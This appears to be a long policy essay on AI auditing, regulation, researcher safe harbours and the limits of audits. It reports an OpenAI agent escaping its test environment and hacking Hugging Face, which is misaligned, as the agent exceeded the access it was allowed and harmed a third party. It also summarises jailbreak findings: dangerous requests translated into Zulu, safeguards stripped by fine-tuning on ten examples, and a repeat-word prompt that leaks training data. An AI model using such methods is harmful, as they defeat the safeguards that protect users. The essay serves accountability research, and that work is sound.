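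Voluntary testing has advantages. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that work by both bodies led to concrete improvements in its systems, and OpenAI wants a stronger CAISI. Engineers may speak more freely to a partner than to an inspector who could fine their employer, and a company under investigation may let its lawyers answer every question as narrowly as possible. Supporters of compulsory testing can reply that bank examiners have candid conversations despite their legal powers, and that a government can reserve those powers for when cooperation fails.

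A law also cannot remove the scientific limits of testing. The institute wrote that the science was too young for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe, so a government could compel a test and still learn little from it. But if the tests are weak, testers need more time and better access, which a law could provide.

### Amodei's proposals

On 30 November 2026, Amodei, who has long promoted voluntary standards, outlined a law that would give American authorities more power over AI development than the EU has. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good practices to attract staff and customers. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks the person to tell the companies they turned down, and he says this almost always works once a few recruits have done it. He nevertheless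 thinks the industry now needs legislation.

Under his plan, a company would have to assess risks whenever it began training a frontier model or started using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents, sharing sensitive details with evaluators or regulators. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test each model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The government could block a release, and could stop training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Every frontier company would have to host embedded evaluators.

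These rules would cover the period before release, when it is disputed whether the AI Act applies. They would also stop Anthropic from ending its arrangement with a reviewer like METR whenever it wanted. The outline does not settle who would decide on redactions, which caused METR's readers the most trouble.

The rest of Amodei's plan would limit how fast AI can improve AI and moderate the pace of the whole industry, though he opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the law he suggests would bar a new model from helping to develop the next one for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of only 14 days. A company that expects its rivals to keep going has a reason to choose the shorter wait, so the gap supports his case for legislation.

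Congress had passed none of this by early December. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, although OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits of their own the same day. Democrats take control of both houses in January and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

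### What drug regulators see

Drug companies also run most of the tests on their own products, and they used to decide which results the public saw. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared published studies of 12 antidepressants with the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency knew of 74 studies and considered 38 of them positive. Medical journals published 37 of those 38, but most of the other 36, which had negative or doubtful results, were not published.

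| What happened to the 36 negative or doubtful studies | Number |
|---|---|
| Nobody published them | 22 |
| Journals presented them as positive | 11 |
| Journals reported them as the FDA saw them | 3 |

A doctor who read every published study would have thought that 94% were positive (48 of 51), when the true figure was 51%. The FDA had the full list because companies had to register studies with it before starting them if they wanted to use the results to get a drug approved. Turner's team could expose the problem because outsiders could obtain the agency's reviews.

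Medical journals began to require public registration in 2005, and Congress made it compulsory for many trials in 2007. Registration requires a company to state in advance what it will measure, which makes it harder to leave a failed trial unreported or switch to a measure that looks better. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by one American institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards, when researchers had to register their trials. Other things changed too, but the drop is large enough to suggest that many of the earlier successes were partly due to flexible reporting.

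An AI regulator could require the same. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to register which results of a chemical or biological test would change their conclusions. A regulator could make this compulsory and require developers to register the model version and the number of runs too. Anyone with access to the register could then see whether a published score was the best of ten runs, or whether a planned test was missing from the published results. The EU's Code does not go this far, because the Office receives its report on a model after the developer knows the results.

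AI tests, however, are much easier to hide than drug trials. A drug trial takes months or years and involves hundreds of patients and their doctors. One engineer can run an AI test in an afternoon, see that the score is acceptable and register the test the next morning as if it had not yet been run. A regulator could counter this by running its own tests that the developer has never seen, and Article 92 gives the AI Office the power to do so.

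Registration also needs enforcement. In 2020, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found that only 41% of about 4,200 American trials legally due to report results had done so within the one-year deadline. The government could have imposed fines of more than $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone.

### Too few inspectors on too little pay

The AI Office may have similar trouble. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that its evaluation unit has 36 staff. METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic took about two and a half people. At that rate, the whole unit could run about 14 such investigations at a time if it did nothing else. Because there are few frontier developers, it could probably examine the most worrying models closely, but it could not do that for every update.

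Pay is a harder problem. The British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service, but frontier laboratories offer more than twice as much for similar work. Governments can recruit people who care about the mission, as the institute has, but will lose some of them. Recruits also often come from the companies they will test. Two of the institute's early leaders, Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung, came from Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

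The authority doesn't have to employ every tester. Under Amodei's plan it could license private organisations, and the AI Office can appoint outside experts. The authority could also charge developers for the work. Company fees pay for roughly two thirds of the FDA's drug review programme, and they let the agency hire enough people to shorten its queues. Critics say the fees have also made the agency too attentive to the industry's timetable. But a company can't withhold a compulsory fee because it dislikes a finding, so compulsory fees are a safer source of money than voluntary contracts.

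### Political control and secrecy

A government can also use testing for its own ends, or lose interest in a subject. One of the British institute's priorities in 2024 was harm to society, including whether AI could manipulate people's beliefs. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they said it would focus on security and not on freedom of speech. Later that year the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the American body's name. Both governments could make these changes without new evidence about which risks were greatest.

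A law gives some protection against this, because ministers cannot rewrite it overnight and companies can challenge decisions in court. But the AI Office answers to the European Commission, a political body, and the EU has already postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

Politicians can still intervene without a law. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) describes how AI executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation came to see his "ad hoc crackdown" as worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for blocking a model, so that officials can't make arbitrary decisions in secret. A company whose model was blocked under such a process would at least know which rule it had broken and where to appeal.

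Secrecy is the more serious weakness of the European system. Developers send their reports on models to the AI Office, which must protect trade secrets and does not have to publish the reports in full. Customers and researchers have not seen the Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, or the answers. The questions may have been excellent, but outsiders would have to trust the Office on that, much as METR's readers have to trust METR.

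Supporters can answer that a public authority, unlike METR, is accountable to a parliament and the courts. That would reassure people more if Parliament saw the evidence. The FDA's example suggests a better arrangement, in which the authority sees everything and then publishes its own review with the genuine secrets removed. Embarrassing findings are more likely to be published if an official who doesn't work for the developer decides what counts as a secret.

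### Rules that stop at the border

The AI Office can keep a model out of Europe, but it can't stop a company from training or using that model in California. A developer might also release a model elsewhere first. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU because it considered the regulations there too unpredictable. If many companies withheld their models, Europeans would lose access to useful products and could still face attacks by models run abroad.

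Developers might also waste a lot of work repeating a test in a slightly different form for each government. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation to turn international standards into practical criteria that assessors in different countries can share. The plan is for national institutions to recognise one another's evidence. This would avoid duplication, but it could also spread a weak test to other countries if the first institute to approve it had been careless.

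A strict law in one large market can influence other markets, since companies often prefer a single process for all their customers. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and around the world. This influence is likely to be strongest for paperwork, because a developer that has written a report for EU or California regulators can easily send it to everyone else. The power to enter a laboratory and test a model doesn't spread as easily from one jurisdiction to another.

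The usual objection to slowing down American companies is competition with China. In response, Amodei would combine domestic rules with strict controls on chip exports to China and better security against theft. The objection applies mostly to his limits on speed, since a few weeks of compulsory testing would reduce an American developer's lead much less than an industry-wide slowdown would.

### Regulatory capture

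David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", economists' term for rules that end up serving the industry they were meant to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He added that it would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

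The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose that testing, paperwork and inspectors cost $10 million a year for each model. For one model, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of it, and a start-up with $20 million would spend half. A firm that maintained 50 small models for different customers could not operate.

Supporters answer that the rules should not apply to those firms. Amodei's plan is for frontier models, and California reserves its heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, for which the same $10 million would be less than 2% of revenue. Under the EU's guidelines, a business that adapts someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most custom models are made with far less computing power than that.

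The exemption has a drawback, because small models can be dangerous too. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about models that people can download and modify until few safeguards remain. An authority could address part of this problem by testing the most capable downloadable models before release, including with their safeguards removed. That would place the burden on the original developer rather than on the businesses that adapt its work. It would still miss a small model that was dangerous on its own.

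Some people who want regulation also distrust Amodei's role in it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei's September essay that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares on the strength of a $30 trillion potential market. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supported regulation but did not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

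This criticism is most convincing against the limits on speed, since a company in the lead has the most to gain if everyone slows down together. It is weaker against compulsory testing. The leading company will usually be the first to build something dangerous, so an authority that can block models could block Anthropic's first. Congress could also adopt the testing rules without the speed limits, as the EU has done.

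The European experience only partly supports the charge. Not all large companies welcomed the AI Act, and Meta still refuses to sign the Code. But in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, a much smaller developer than its American rivals, asked for a two-year delay. Mistral later signed the Code, so a company of its size could evidently bear the costs, though a newer one may not be able to.

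Sacks would leave it to developers to ensure that AI is safe. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he suggested that fears of harm from AI were overblown and said, "I think this is becoming a panic." He may be right about the size of the danger, but the companies hold most of the evidence of it, so someone who thinks the fears are exaggerated should also want an inspector who can check.

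## The case for scrutiny without the developer's permission

A researcher who tests a released model from an ordinary account needs neither a contract with the developer nor an inspector's legal powers. The developer does not choose who does this work and cannot redact the results or stop the project. Most supporters of uninvited scrutiny also want audits and inspections, but they think someone must be free to publish when an auditor has agreed to keep quiet or a regulator has lost interest. They want companies and lawmakers to make publishing less risky.

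Uninvited researchers have already found many flaws in AI systems. In 2023 alone, they showed that GPT-4 would answer many dangerous requests if they were translated into languages such as Zulu, and that anyone could strip the safeguards from GPT-3.5 by retraining it on ten examples through OpenAI's service, for less than 20 cents. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites about twenty such studies and points out that developers benefit from learning about these flaws before they cause major harm.

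Uninvited reviewers can also hold every company to the same standard. METR, which depends on the companies' cooperation, avoided inviting comparisons between them in its risk report. An outsider can give several companies' products the same test and say which did worst.

### Naming the companies

The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, sold such software to other businesses. None of the three reported accuracy on existing tests in its product documentation. Those tests would have revealed little about darker-skinned people anyway, because lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one common set of photographs and 86% of another.

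Buolamwini and Gebru therefore made their own test from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types. In spring 2017 they ran the portraits through all three products, using the same access as any paying customer.

The products were right 88% to 94% of the time overall, which a company could have advertised as a good result. But they made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men and misclassified between a fifth and a third of darker-skinned women. Poor photographs could not fully explain this gap. Among the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included many people of both skin tones, all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women.

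In December 2017 the researchers sent their paper to the three companies without naming them in it. They published the names in February 2018. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Company | Error on lighter men, 2017 | Error on darker women, 2017 | Error on darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
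| Megvii (Face++) | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions of their software, IBM after 66 days and the others after about six months. They could not have trained it on the test photographs, because the researchers had not yet shared them with any company or the public.

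This suggests that naming companies works, but it does not prove that the named companies improved faster than the others. Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos, which may have done even worse that year and improved since. They could show only that in 2018 these two companies did about as badly on darker women as the named companies had done a year earlier. The sample was also small, with only five companies.

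IBM had tested its new version too, and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker women on its own replica of the test. The outside researchers' figure was almost five times as high. IBM had counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, while the researchers counted every answer. A customer who used the software without that cut-off would have had the higher error rate.

The audits had effects beyond these products. Civil rights groups and members of Congress cited them in letters to companies and federal agencies. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms and found that many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. San Francisco and several other cities restricted the technology. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM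 left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to the police, at least temporarily. The protests probably explain the timing, but the audits had given campaigners much of their evidence.

IBM responded by collecting a more diverse set of faces to make its software fairer, but it took them from Flickr photographs without asking the people in them. Testing for one kind of harm does not give a company a reason to avoid causing others.

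### Bans, lawsuits and moving targets

Buolamwini and Gebru could test the software by using it as customers did, to classify photographs. Testing a chatbot's safeguards is harder because the researcher has to ask for things the developer forbids. Longpre and colleagues reviewed leading developers' terms of service in early 2024 and found that most prohibited this kind of research and let the company close a researcher's account without explanation. Someone who studies these models for a living could then lose access to everything else they were working on.

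The researchers knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended users' accounts during public-interest work. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, for investigating whether it copied other people's work. Its terms warned users who infringed copyright that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

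This evidence comes from the researchers' own and their colleagues' experience, and they say OpenAI was often lax about enforcing its rules. But they could not count the people who never started research. They also describe subtler effects, such as researchers choosing milder subjects to stay out of trouble, or getting better access because they knew someone at OpenAI.

Researchers are probably less likely to be sued than suspended, but a lawsuit is much more expensive. In the United States, a company can sue someone for accessing a computer without authorisation or for getting around technical protections on copyrighted work. In 2020 a federal court held that researchers who broke a website's terms to study discrimination would not be committing a crime under the computer fraud law, but a company can still sue for breach of contract. The social network X did so in 2023 after the Center for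 Countering Digital Hate published research on hate speech there. A judge dismissed the case eight months later, finding that X wanted to punish the centre for its speech, but a small research group might not survive eight months of legal bills.

Even when nobody interferes, an outsider may struggle to interpret a result. In 2023 a team from Stanford and Berkeley asked two versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 98% for the March version to 2% for the June version. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number on the list was prime. The model had mostly switched from guessing "yes" to guessing "no", so the June version may have been no worse at arithmetic.

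OpenAI had at least labelled the two versions. If a developer changes a model without telling anyone, an outsider who gets a different result cannot tell whether the earlier study was wrong or the model has changed. Outsiders also often cannot tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it.

None of this affects models that people can download and run on their own computers. Partly for that reason, a lot of the early safety research used Meta's Llama 2. This is unfair to companies that publish their models, because their openness exposes them to more criticism.

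### Promises not to sue or suspend

Longpre and colleagues want developers to make two promises to good-faith researchers. A legal safe harbour would commit the company not to sue them or claim that they broke its terms. A technical safe harbour would commit it to making reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, offering a transparent appeal if it does, and restoring accounts it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would protect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

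For protection for researchers to work, the company can't be the only judge of whether they acted in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved that judgement for themselves in their policies on security research. A company could then withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it, which is when the researcher would need protection most.

Criminals might pretend to be researchers. This is manageable for the legal safe harbour, which protects only people who can later show that they followed the rules, so someone who finds a flaw and sells it gets no protection. It is harder to manage for the technical safe harbour, because requests for bomb-making instructions look much the same whoever sends them. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers' accounts in advance. Researchers would still need permission, but the organisation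 granting it would have less to lose than the developer if they found a problem.

Developers have adopted only parts of this proposal. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft, though the researchers found the scope unclear. In February 2025, Stanford HAI reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, and to support them if someone else does.

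HackerOne's scheme is voluntary, and the largest developers have tended to prefer their own rules. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI chooses who joins its network of outside testers and which of them to use. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find and asks only to coordinate the timing. But its policy covers people whose sole purpose is to find a reportable vulnerability, so it is a poor fit for someone measuring bias, for example.

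American law has a similar gap. In 2022 the Department of Justice said prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. Researchers also asked for an exemption from the copyright law on technical protections so they could study bias in AI. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, reasoning that the real obstacle was the companies' control over their own services.

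A company's promise cannot protect anyone from criminal charges. This matters most for tests of whether a model will produce child sexual abuse images, because if it does, the test has created an illegal image. In November 2025 the British government proposed a law that would let authorised organisations run such tests.

### Where to report a flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw also has to decide whom to tell. Software security has settled procedures for this. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the 2024 workshop described by Stanford HAI that when he found a flaw in an AI system, he wrote a paper and posted it online. A flaw in a model may also affect every product that other companies have built on it, and he had no obvious way to alert them all.

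In 2023, Carlini and his colleagues discovered that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it reveal pieces of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. That protected ChatGPT's users, but some flaws affect several developers. A string of odd characters that gets past one model's safeguards often works on competitors' models too.

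In 2025 Longpre and another large group of researchers proposed a shared system for reporting AI flaws. People would use a standard form, developers would accept reports about any kind of harm, not just security, and a central body would pass each report to everyone affected. That body would also keep a public record of known flaws, which no single developer would control.

Such a centre would need enough staff to cope with bad reports. The maintainers of curl, a program that millions of devices use to transfer data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports in early 2026 because people were sending them so many worthless ones written by AI. A standard form might help filter these out, though people could also use AI to fill it in.

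### What researchers can demand in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets vetted researchers obtain some internal data from large online platforms and search engines even if the companies object. The data-access rule covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026) explains that since October 2025, researchers have been able to request data to study risks such as illegal content and harm to mental health. Before the DSA, such access depended on what the platforms chose to offer, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

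Researchers apply to a national regulator, not to the company. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them and publish their results free of charge. A company can object that a request would expose trade secrets or create a security risk, but it has to suggest another way to provide the data, and the regulator decides. Anthropic, by contrast, judges for itself whether its redactions to METR's reports are justified.

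On 31 August 2026 the European Commission brought ChatGPT under these rules as a very large search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users, more than three times the threshold. OpenAI will have to assess the risks of that function, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The law firm Slaughter and May gives January 2027 as the deadline, so nobody yet knows how well these requirements will work for a chatbot.

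The designation covers only the search function of the service people use in Europe, so researchers could not demand to test an unreleased model. They might have more success requesting documents. The detailed rules, which the European Commission (2025) published in July, give the results of pre-launch tests on new features as an example of data that researchers may request. If that includes safety tests of ChatGPT's search, researchers could obtain results that OpenAI chose not to publish. OpenAI would probably argue that some of these are trade secrets.

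The Commission has enforced a related duty, to let researchers collect public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because X had obstructed this kind of research. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that US House Republicans portrayed the decision as censorship. European regulators may therefore come under political pressure if they enforce the rules against OpenAI.

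### Rerunning the developer's tests

Some organisations check published scores by running the tests themselves. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, puts each new model through the same set of tests and combines the results into an index. It also measures the models' speed and cost. Epoch AI, a research group, runs several difficult benchmarks and publishes the scores. Because each group tests all models the same way, its figures are easier to compare than those in different developers' system cards, where a different harness can change the score.

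Outside testers' results sometimes differ a lot from the developer's. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test that Epoch had created. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch tested it and it scored about 10%. Epoch used 290 problems, which put the standard error of its score below two percentage points, too small for chance to explain the gap.

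OpenAI's figure came from a real test, which gave o3 much more computing time and probably used an earlier set of 180 problems. The model it released was a different version, tuned for everyday use. OpenAI's original chart included a lower score, close to Epoch's, for o3 with less computing time. But most people remembered the 25%, and without Epoch's test they would have had little reason to doubt that it described the model they could buy.

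Epoch, however, had ties to OpenAI, which had paid for FrontierMath and had most of its problems and answers. Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing this until OpenAI announced o3. A group that reruns tests can therefore have the same conflicts of interest as an invited auditor.

A case from September 2024 shows why public access matters. The head of the start-up HyperWrite announced Reflection 70B, calling it the best downloadable model in the world. Artificial Analysis tested the published version and found that it did worse on a general knowledge test than the Meta model it was supposedly based on. The developers then offered access to a private version, which scored much better, but Artificial Analysis could not tell why they had released a different one. A reviewer who had used only the private version would have given the public a much too favourable impression of the published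 one.

### After the decision to release

Nearly all of this scrutiny happens too late to affect the decision to release a model. If a model can help someone build a weapon, its first users may discover this before researchers do. The developer can fix or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded.

Some of the most capable models may never reach independent researchers. A researcher with an ordinary account can test Claude Fable 5.1 but not the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.1. Outsiders also could not have tested the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, because the public learned about it only after the hack.

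Outsiders also can't discover some facts about a released model by using it. Reuel and colleagues found that outside studies covered bias and harmful content well but included almost nothing on the working conditions of data labelers. Estimates of environmental damage depend on where the computing takes place, and one interviewee said some providers "will not tell you the zip code of their data center". Outside researchers also concentrate on popular American and Chinese models, so a less popular model may receive no scrutiny.

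Supporters of uninvited scrutiny can reply that a release is rarely final. Developers update their models often, and IBM replaced its face-analysis software in just over two months. Outsiders' work also influences how developers test later models, and a flaw found in one model can become something the developer checks before releasing the next. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported results in their system cards from BBQ, a test of social bias that researchers at New York University published in 2021.

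This does not help with a dangerous model that nobody outside the company has seen. In that case, supporters rely mostly on employees to speak up. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to agree never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It stopped after journalists reported the practice. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and since August 2026 EU law has also protected people who report violations of the AI Act.

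Whistleblowers can reveal a test that the developer left out of its system card, or a warning that managers ignored. But they have to know about the problem and recognise how serious it is, and speaking up may damage their careers. They also can't safely take the model with them for others to test, so outsiders may have only the whistleblower's account and the company's to compare.

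## The case that audits will not produce accountability

Two groups doubt that audits will make AI developers accountable, for different reasons. Critical scholars, mostly in accounting, law and the social sciences, expect audits to make companies look responsible without changing what they do. Some computer scientists and much of the industry question how much outsiders can learn from testing a model.

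### Checking the paperwork

In the 1990s, British governments were putting hospitals, schools and universities through a growing number of audits. In *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999), first published in 1997, the accounting scholar Michael Power traced this growth to political demands for accountability and control, and argued that audits could not deliver what people expected of them.

It is hard to tell in a few weeks whether a hospital treats its patients well, but much easier to check whether it has a system for monitoring treatment and whether the forms are complete. So auditors tend to examine the system, and the hospital creates records for them. Some organisations appoint a few people to satisfy the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. In others, staff begin to work towards whatever the auditors count.

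Value-for-money audits were supposed to examine whether public policies worked, but in practice they mostly measured costs and countable outputs, according to a summary of Power's research for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) suggests that the audit trail keeps such effects going, because people who regularly produce records for auditors come to treat this as a normal part of the job.

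The same could easily happen with AI companies. Most developers' safety frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development. An auditor could truthfully certify that a company had followed such a framework almost whatever the company did.

Power's evidence came largely from British public services and accounting, so it shows that audits can decay like this but not that AI audits must. He also chose not to rest his argument on a definition of auditing, so it covers medical reviews, quality certificates and company accounts, though some of these involve much more direct testing than others.

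METR's pre-release review of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on scores and answers that Anthropic supplied. Supporters of AI audits can point out that METR found Anthropic's staff survey inadequate and used its own tests instead. But an auditor with ten days and only a few tests of its own will struggle to do much more than check the documents it is given.

### Audit-washing

A poor audit may be worse than none if it convinces customers or regulators that a system has been properly checked. Goodman and Trehu (2022), in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, warned that this could happen under new and proposed laws in Europe and the United States. Legislators were calling for audits of algorithms without settling who could conduct them, what they had to cover or which standards applied. A company could then limit an audit to questions its system would easily pass and advertise the result.

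*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that comes close to this. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its tools for early-career and campus recruitment. HireVue decided the scope of the audit. It later announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, but only after a privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's analysis.

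This case shows that a company can get good publicity from a narrow audit, but not how often that happens. Most paid audits are private, so the honest and useful ones are hard to count too. The number of audits is probably growing, since the AI Now Institute notes that policymakers' interest has created a fast-developing audit industry. Those auditors need clients, and a client can usually choose a less demanding auditor next time.

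Many of these critics want better audits, not fewer. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that internal auditing easily becomes "safety-washing" and that industry-led standards lack credibility. It prefers external audits and proposes a board to set the standards. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) proposes that governments require audits by professionals who follow established standards under public oversight. New York City already requires annual audits of AI hiring tools. A law could have taken the choice of scope away from HireVue, but this only helps if the law sets a good scope.

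### Which audits led to action

Birhane and colleagues made the broadest attempt to find out what audits achieve. They defined an AI audit as an independent evaluation of a specific system for the purpose of accountability. They collected 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, mostly by reading through conference proceedings, and then examined selected auditors outside academia.

| Auditors | Who they examined | What followed |
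|---|---|---|
| Academics | 341 studies | Often unclear; occasionally a company improved its product |
| Journalists | ProPublica and The Markup | Regulatory action, lawsuits and changes to products |
| Campaign groups | Six organisations | Court victories, moratoriums and press coverage |
| Government bodies | Britain's data protection regulator and the US standards institute | Fines from the regulator, guidance from the institute |
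| Law firms | Three firms | Major changes won by Foxglove, which represents people harmed; little visible from the two commercial firms |
| Consultancies | Three firms | Mostly unclear |

Journalists had the most impact. Their investigations contributed to a settlement in which the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using an audience tool for housing adverts. They also helped end the use of a liver-transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Among the campaign groups, the American Civil Liberties Union won a court order in Idaho that stopped an algorithm from cutting support for people with developmental disabilities.

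Academics were often less interested in forcing change. Only 14% of the abstracts for their studies of products, models and algorithms mentioned accountability, while about a third mentioned bias. The academic audits with the clearest effects usually named a company and attracted the attention of journalists, campaigners or regulators, as *Gender Shades* did.

Birhane and colleagues concluded that an audit's goals, target and publicity mattered more than whether it took place before or after release, and that specific demands also helped. They count anyone under contract to the company as an internal auditor, which would include METR at Anthropic. Internal auditors get access earlier and see more, but may face conflicts of interest, censorship or managers who ignore them.

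*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) takes a fairly hopeful view of the survey, noting that audits outside academia often lead to significant sanctions and changes. That is true of the survey's examples, but Birhane and colleagues chose some of the most prominent journalists and campaigners and compared their work with hundreds of ordinary academic papers. A random sample of newspaper investigations might look much less impressive. The consultancies may also have persuaded clients to make changes that nobody announced.

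Some of the survey's examples are weaker than they look. The British regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data, but the case had more to do with letting young children use the service than with testing an AI system. The survey also lists a £17 million fine for Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, but that figure was provisional. The final fine was about £7.5 million, and Clearview fought it in court for years.

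The survey therefore suggests that an audit achieves more when someone with power or an audience takes up its findings, but it doesn't prove that the type of auditor made the difference. None of its main examples involved testing a frontier model for catastrophic risks before release, so it may be weak evidence of whether METR or Apollo will influence the companies they examine. Birhane and colleagues still see auditing as part of holding AI companies to account, but not as enough on its own, and they want policymakers to attach more consequences to the results.

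### Safety outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay, that a model's safety depends largely on how and where people use it. This would be a problem even for an honest auditor with complete access to the model.

A phishing email, which lures people to a malicious website, may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to click a link. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. If, say, one in 10,000 requests for such an email comes from a criminal, and nothing in the text distinguishes that request from the others, the model can stop the criminal only by refusing the other 9,999 requests as well. Similarly, a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

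This means that when harmful and harmless requests look the same, examining the model alone can't show that it is safe from misuse. The conclusion is narrower than the essay's title suggests, because Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse and said that their argument applied less strongly to problems such as bias and accidents. They also accepted a few exceptions, including child sexual abuse images, which are harmful whatever the user intends. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that blanket statements are unhelpful because some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the setting where people use it.

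Outside testing can still be useful under this argument, and Narayanan and Kapoor wanted outsiders to lead it. A developer that built the most powerful hacking tool it could around its own model might discover a danger it couldn't remove. It would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model that criminals could use, so it would be better off not finding out. Outsiders have less reason to avoid the answer, though Narayanan and Kapoor warned that a few funders with similar views had paid for much of the research on biological risks.

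They wanted these tests to provide early warning. If outsiders found that a model could carry out a whole hacking campaign, for example, email providers and other potential targets could strengthen their defences. Such tests can reveal important changes in risk. The essay argued that laboratory work was a bigger obstacle to a biological attack than finding information. But in 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 44% on the harder version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, while expert virologists averaged about 22%. That score suggests that laboratory work is becoming less of an obstacle, though it can't show who will misuse the model.

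Supporters of auditing also reply that auditors can look beyond the model. Farley and Lansang want audits to cover the training data and how people use the system, and Brundage and colleagues want them to cover the whole company, including its internal use of AI. That would help with cases like the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face when its test environment failed to contain it.

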